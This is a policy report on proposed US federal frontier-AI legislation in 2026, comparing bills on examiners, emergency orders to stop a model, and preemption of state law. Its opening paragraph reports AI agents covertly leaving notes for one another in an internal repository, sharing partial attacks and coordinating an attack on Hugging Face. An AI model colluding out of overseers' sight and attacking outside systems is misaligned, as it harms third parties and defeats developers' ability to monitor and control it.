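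The Hugging Face attack originated in this period. OpenAI's security researchers traced it back to early May, when agents working with an unreleased model struggled with their assigned tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. The attack followed in July. A review of models nearly ready for launch would probably have come too late to catch the notes.

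Critics saw the same gap in the leaked terms. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports the concern that the framework does not address harmful capabilities that companies are still building or testing. Release control also gives the government little influence over a company that decides not to sell its best model, since the company could use the model to do research or build its successor without ever reaching the release step.

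One leaked term might narrow the gap. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the government would control internal use for up to 30 days. But the phrase may refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders when officials hold a company's model. Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would start only when the company submits the model, after most of the internal use in the example has happened.

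Governments still have reasons to concentrate on release. Far more people can misuse a model once it is public, and a government with few testers has to choose where to send them. A company's staff also need to use an unfinished model to find its flaws, so banning internal use until officials had tested the model would delay safety work along with other work. A lighter rule could require the company to notify the government when staff first get access and to report what its monitoring finds. California already asks large developers for regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but it receives them in confidence and does not test the models.

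## What a federal statute would add to promises made company by company

Anthropic's agreement with the Commerce Department binds only Anthropic, and the White House keeps its framework for reviewing new models secret. A federal statute could set public terms for every frontier developer. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, but legislators, companies and campaigners had made a range of proposals.

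### The main proposals

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill's requirements grow with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it needs continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private examiner licensed by the Commerce Department.

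Companies would still write their own frameworks, as they do under California's SB 53, but Commerce would set minimum requirements. The private examiner would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. The bill's test, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is quite permissive. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion could pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected cost of the disaster is only $100 billion.

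The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, it would require developers that earn at least $500 million a year in revenue from a very large model to maintain the ability to slow it down or shut it off. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Tom's Hardware describes the trigger as a deployed model causing catastrophic harm. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes it more broadly, as covering systems that could cause such harm, which would allow an order to come early enough to prevent it.

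Anthropic wrote a bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until *Politico* published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

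*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the tougher bills that followed the November elections. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before any advanced model is released. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

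| Proposal | Who examines developers? | Who can stop a model? | What happens to state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private examiners licensed by Commerce | The commerce secretary | States cannot impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge | Some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting lose their force |
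| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | The government | Stronger state laws survive |

Other proposals are outlines. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November document that names no author, borrows from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards. The document does not explain who could stop a release or how a company could appeal. OpenAI's June blueprint is also a policy paper. The company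 based its case for federal rules on risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, and on early signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting by either CAISI or licensed private examiners. He points out that under the July FRONTIER Act, examiners must report an imminent catastrophe, but nobody has to decide before a launch whether the model is safe enough to release. The MONITOR Act would fill that gap.

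### After the November elections

None of these proposals has become law. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a Senate bill that sources called the only one with a chance before 2027. That bill was not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted on 4 December.

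Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is therefore the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Anthropic's bill never had a sponsor, and the company said it would revise the text after safety advocates attacked it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

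The executive branch has acted without a federal statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a step the six signatories of September's Joint Commitment had already promised to take.

### Stopping a dangerous model under two bills

Suppose that on 1 March an examiner concludes that a model already on sale could help criminals shut down a regional power grid. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the case could run like this:

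1. By 4 March, the examiner refers the matter to the commerce secretary.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order that day, and it takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Normally the company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The secretary can skip that step if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing.
3. The company has until 14 March to request a hearing. The secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
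4. If the company applies on the last day, the secretary has until 13 April to decide. The provisional order lapses by 18 April unless a final order replaces it.
5. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. The company can now sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

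The company gets no ordinary court review until the final order. Before then, a court can hear only claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. The block on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so a similar block under this bill could begin and end before a judge looked at the evidence. The hearing would take place inside the Commerce Department, before the secretary who issued the order or an officer the secretary chose.

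Even so, the company would be better placed than Anthropic was. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end it. The bill's test for cyber weapons also covers only help that is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued that its model gave attackers nothing new. It is unclear whether that argument would have succeeded, because Anthropic's evidence was that other AI models could find the same flaws. Another clause excludes public information from the definition of catastrophic risk only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

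The newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026) explains in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* that, under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would report a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, but halting the model would require a federal judge's order. The model would stay on sale until the government had persuaded the judge that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, though a technical dispute about an AI model might take longer.

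Which bill handles the first few days better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Acting before a judge has ruled is worthwhile if

chance that the danger is real × daily harm > chance that it is not × daily cost of a mistaken block

If a real attack would cause $1 billion of harm a day and a mistaken block would cost $20 million a day, it makes sense to act first when the chance of real danger exceeds about 2 percent. This favours the FRONTIER Act at the start, but it does not justify keeping courts out for up to 45 days, because a judge could review the order while the model was offline. A bill that combined an immediate order with a court hearing within a week would avoid the worst delay of each approach.

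Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The process would probably be slower, since Commerce blocked Fable 5 in an afternoon. But Commerce used an export power that may not cover remote access at all, and a slower power that clearly exists could be more useful against a company willing to sue.

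### What changes when the terms are in a statute

A statute would apply the same test to every developer it covers. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's but was treated very differently, and asks whether a report of a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would still single out one company, but the secretary would have to justify it under a standard that also applied to its rivals.

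Under a federal statute, companies could no longer choose how much to promise, or withdraw when a promise became expensive. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a new violation. For the company in the earlier example, which gained $70 million by skipping tests and had a 50 percent chance of being caught, the maximum expected fine would exceed the gain if the violation lasted more than 140 days. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

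The government would also learn more. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. They have 72 hours to do so, so the Act would probably have forced OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack to Commerce within days of discovering it. Both the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act also cover models that only the developer's own staff use, which the current release process largely misses.

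#### Limits on officials

The July FRONTIER Act restricts the government in ways that no company's promise could. The secretary must publish final orders, with some redactions, and send every emergency order to Congress within three days. The bill also makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the company could sue.

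That protection depends on the reason officials give. A future commerce secretary could use export controls again by citing the danger of foreign military use, as Lutnick did in June, and denying that it amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Center for American Progress proposes a broader rule, under which disclosure and court review would apply whatever legal authority officials used, and Congress might be able to override the restriction. This rule would better protect companies from a president who wanted to punish one of them, but officials would lose some flexibility in real export cases.

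### Would the rules keep up?

AI developers release new models every few months, while regulators can take years to write a rule. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would not have to meet them until September 2028. The emergency power would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem.

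Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law, and Commerce could not extend it to cover them. The drafters seem to have worried more about covering too many companies than too few.

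The usual reply is to put the goals in the statute and leave the details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act does this for safety frameworks, whose minimum requirements Commerce would have to review every year. The SAFE AI Act goes much further by letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to keep a specified level of human oversight. The oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such broad power could let CAISI respond to almost any change in the technology, but companies would find it harder to predict what the law required. People who support a statute mainly to limit officials' discretion may not welcome that power.

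### Who would do the examining?

CAISI could not carry out any of the more ambitious plans on its current budget. Sexton proposes at least $100 million a year. With $100 million, CAISI could spend at most $5 million on each of 20 reviews a year, compared with $750,000 now. Congress would have to renew the money every year, including years when nothing had gone wrong.

Private examiners would spare the taxpayer most of that expense and could pay higher salaries. But the developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring examiners to show that they are independent of the industry. It also requires Commerce to revoke an examiner's licence if models the examiner verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the examiner had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. The bill protects licensed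 examiners from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may persuade cautious firms to enter the market but removes one reason to be thorough.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would start with government examiners and gradually hand work to approved private ones as a reliable market develops. This order is sensible because the government would learn what a good examination looks like before it had to judge private examiners' work.

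### Large developers and small ones

Large companies can influence a statute at least as easily as they can influence an agency. Early in 2026, Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million on congressional races, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who support AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A federal law could easily follow the same pattern and make companies' current practice the most that anyone can require of them.

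Anthropic's draft shows how lobbying could weaken a statute and how public scrutiny can prevent it. The company had privately offered legislators a high bar for blocking a model. Once the text became public, critics could compare it line by line with the FRONTIER Act, and the company retreated. Nobody outside the talks could make such a comparison with the terms Anthropic negotiated with Commerce in June. Lobbyists have many opportunities to influence legislation, but the process eventually produces a public text and recorded votes.

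Even a well-meant law might hurt smaller developers, since a start-up may struggle to pay for audits that Google could easily afford. The FRONTIER Act's tiers address much of this concern. Rep. Obernolte's office argued that linking the duties to large AI investments lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. A company that spent $300 million over three years would not need a federal framework or an auditor, though it would still have to report incidents if it trained a frontier model.

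The tiers leave a gap because a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold. A company could spend $5 billion on a powerful model, keep it for internal research, sell almost nothing and avoid the framework and the audits. Removing the revenue test would close this gap without burdening companies that spend little.

### Federal law and the states

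The Great American AI Act, the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden a wide range of state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought this one feature would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" (quoted in Roll Call, 2026).

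The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state law. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI. They could also protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. But they could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports. "New" could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or only those that states adopt later. On the first reading, parts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act might become unenforceable.

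Supporters of an override want to spare companies from following fifty sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework must replace state laws because a patchwork is costly and self-defeating. For catastrophic risk, the cost is still fairly small because New York's law closely follows California's, but it would rise if states began to set conflicting safety standards. An override would do more harm if the federal law were weak, since states could no longer make up for its faults. ARI would therefore allow one only where the federal law meets minimum conditions, and only for the functions that Congress takes over.

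Anthropic took a similar position in June, urging Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (The American Bazaar, 2026). Four months later, its own draft would have overridden some state rules. The company could reply that it considered its bill rigorous enough, but many supporters of its June position disagreed.

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare all leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This removes the main reason safety advocates had to oppose a federal law, but it may lose the bills support elsewhere. President Trump has urged Congress to replace state AI rules with a national one, and companies that would accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules would still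 have to follow stronger state laws. If Trump vetoed a bill because it left those laws in place, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass it.
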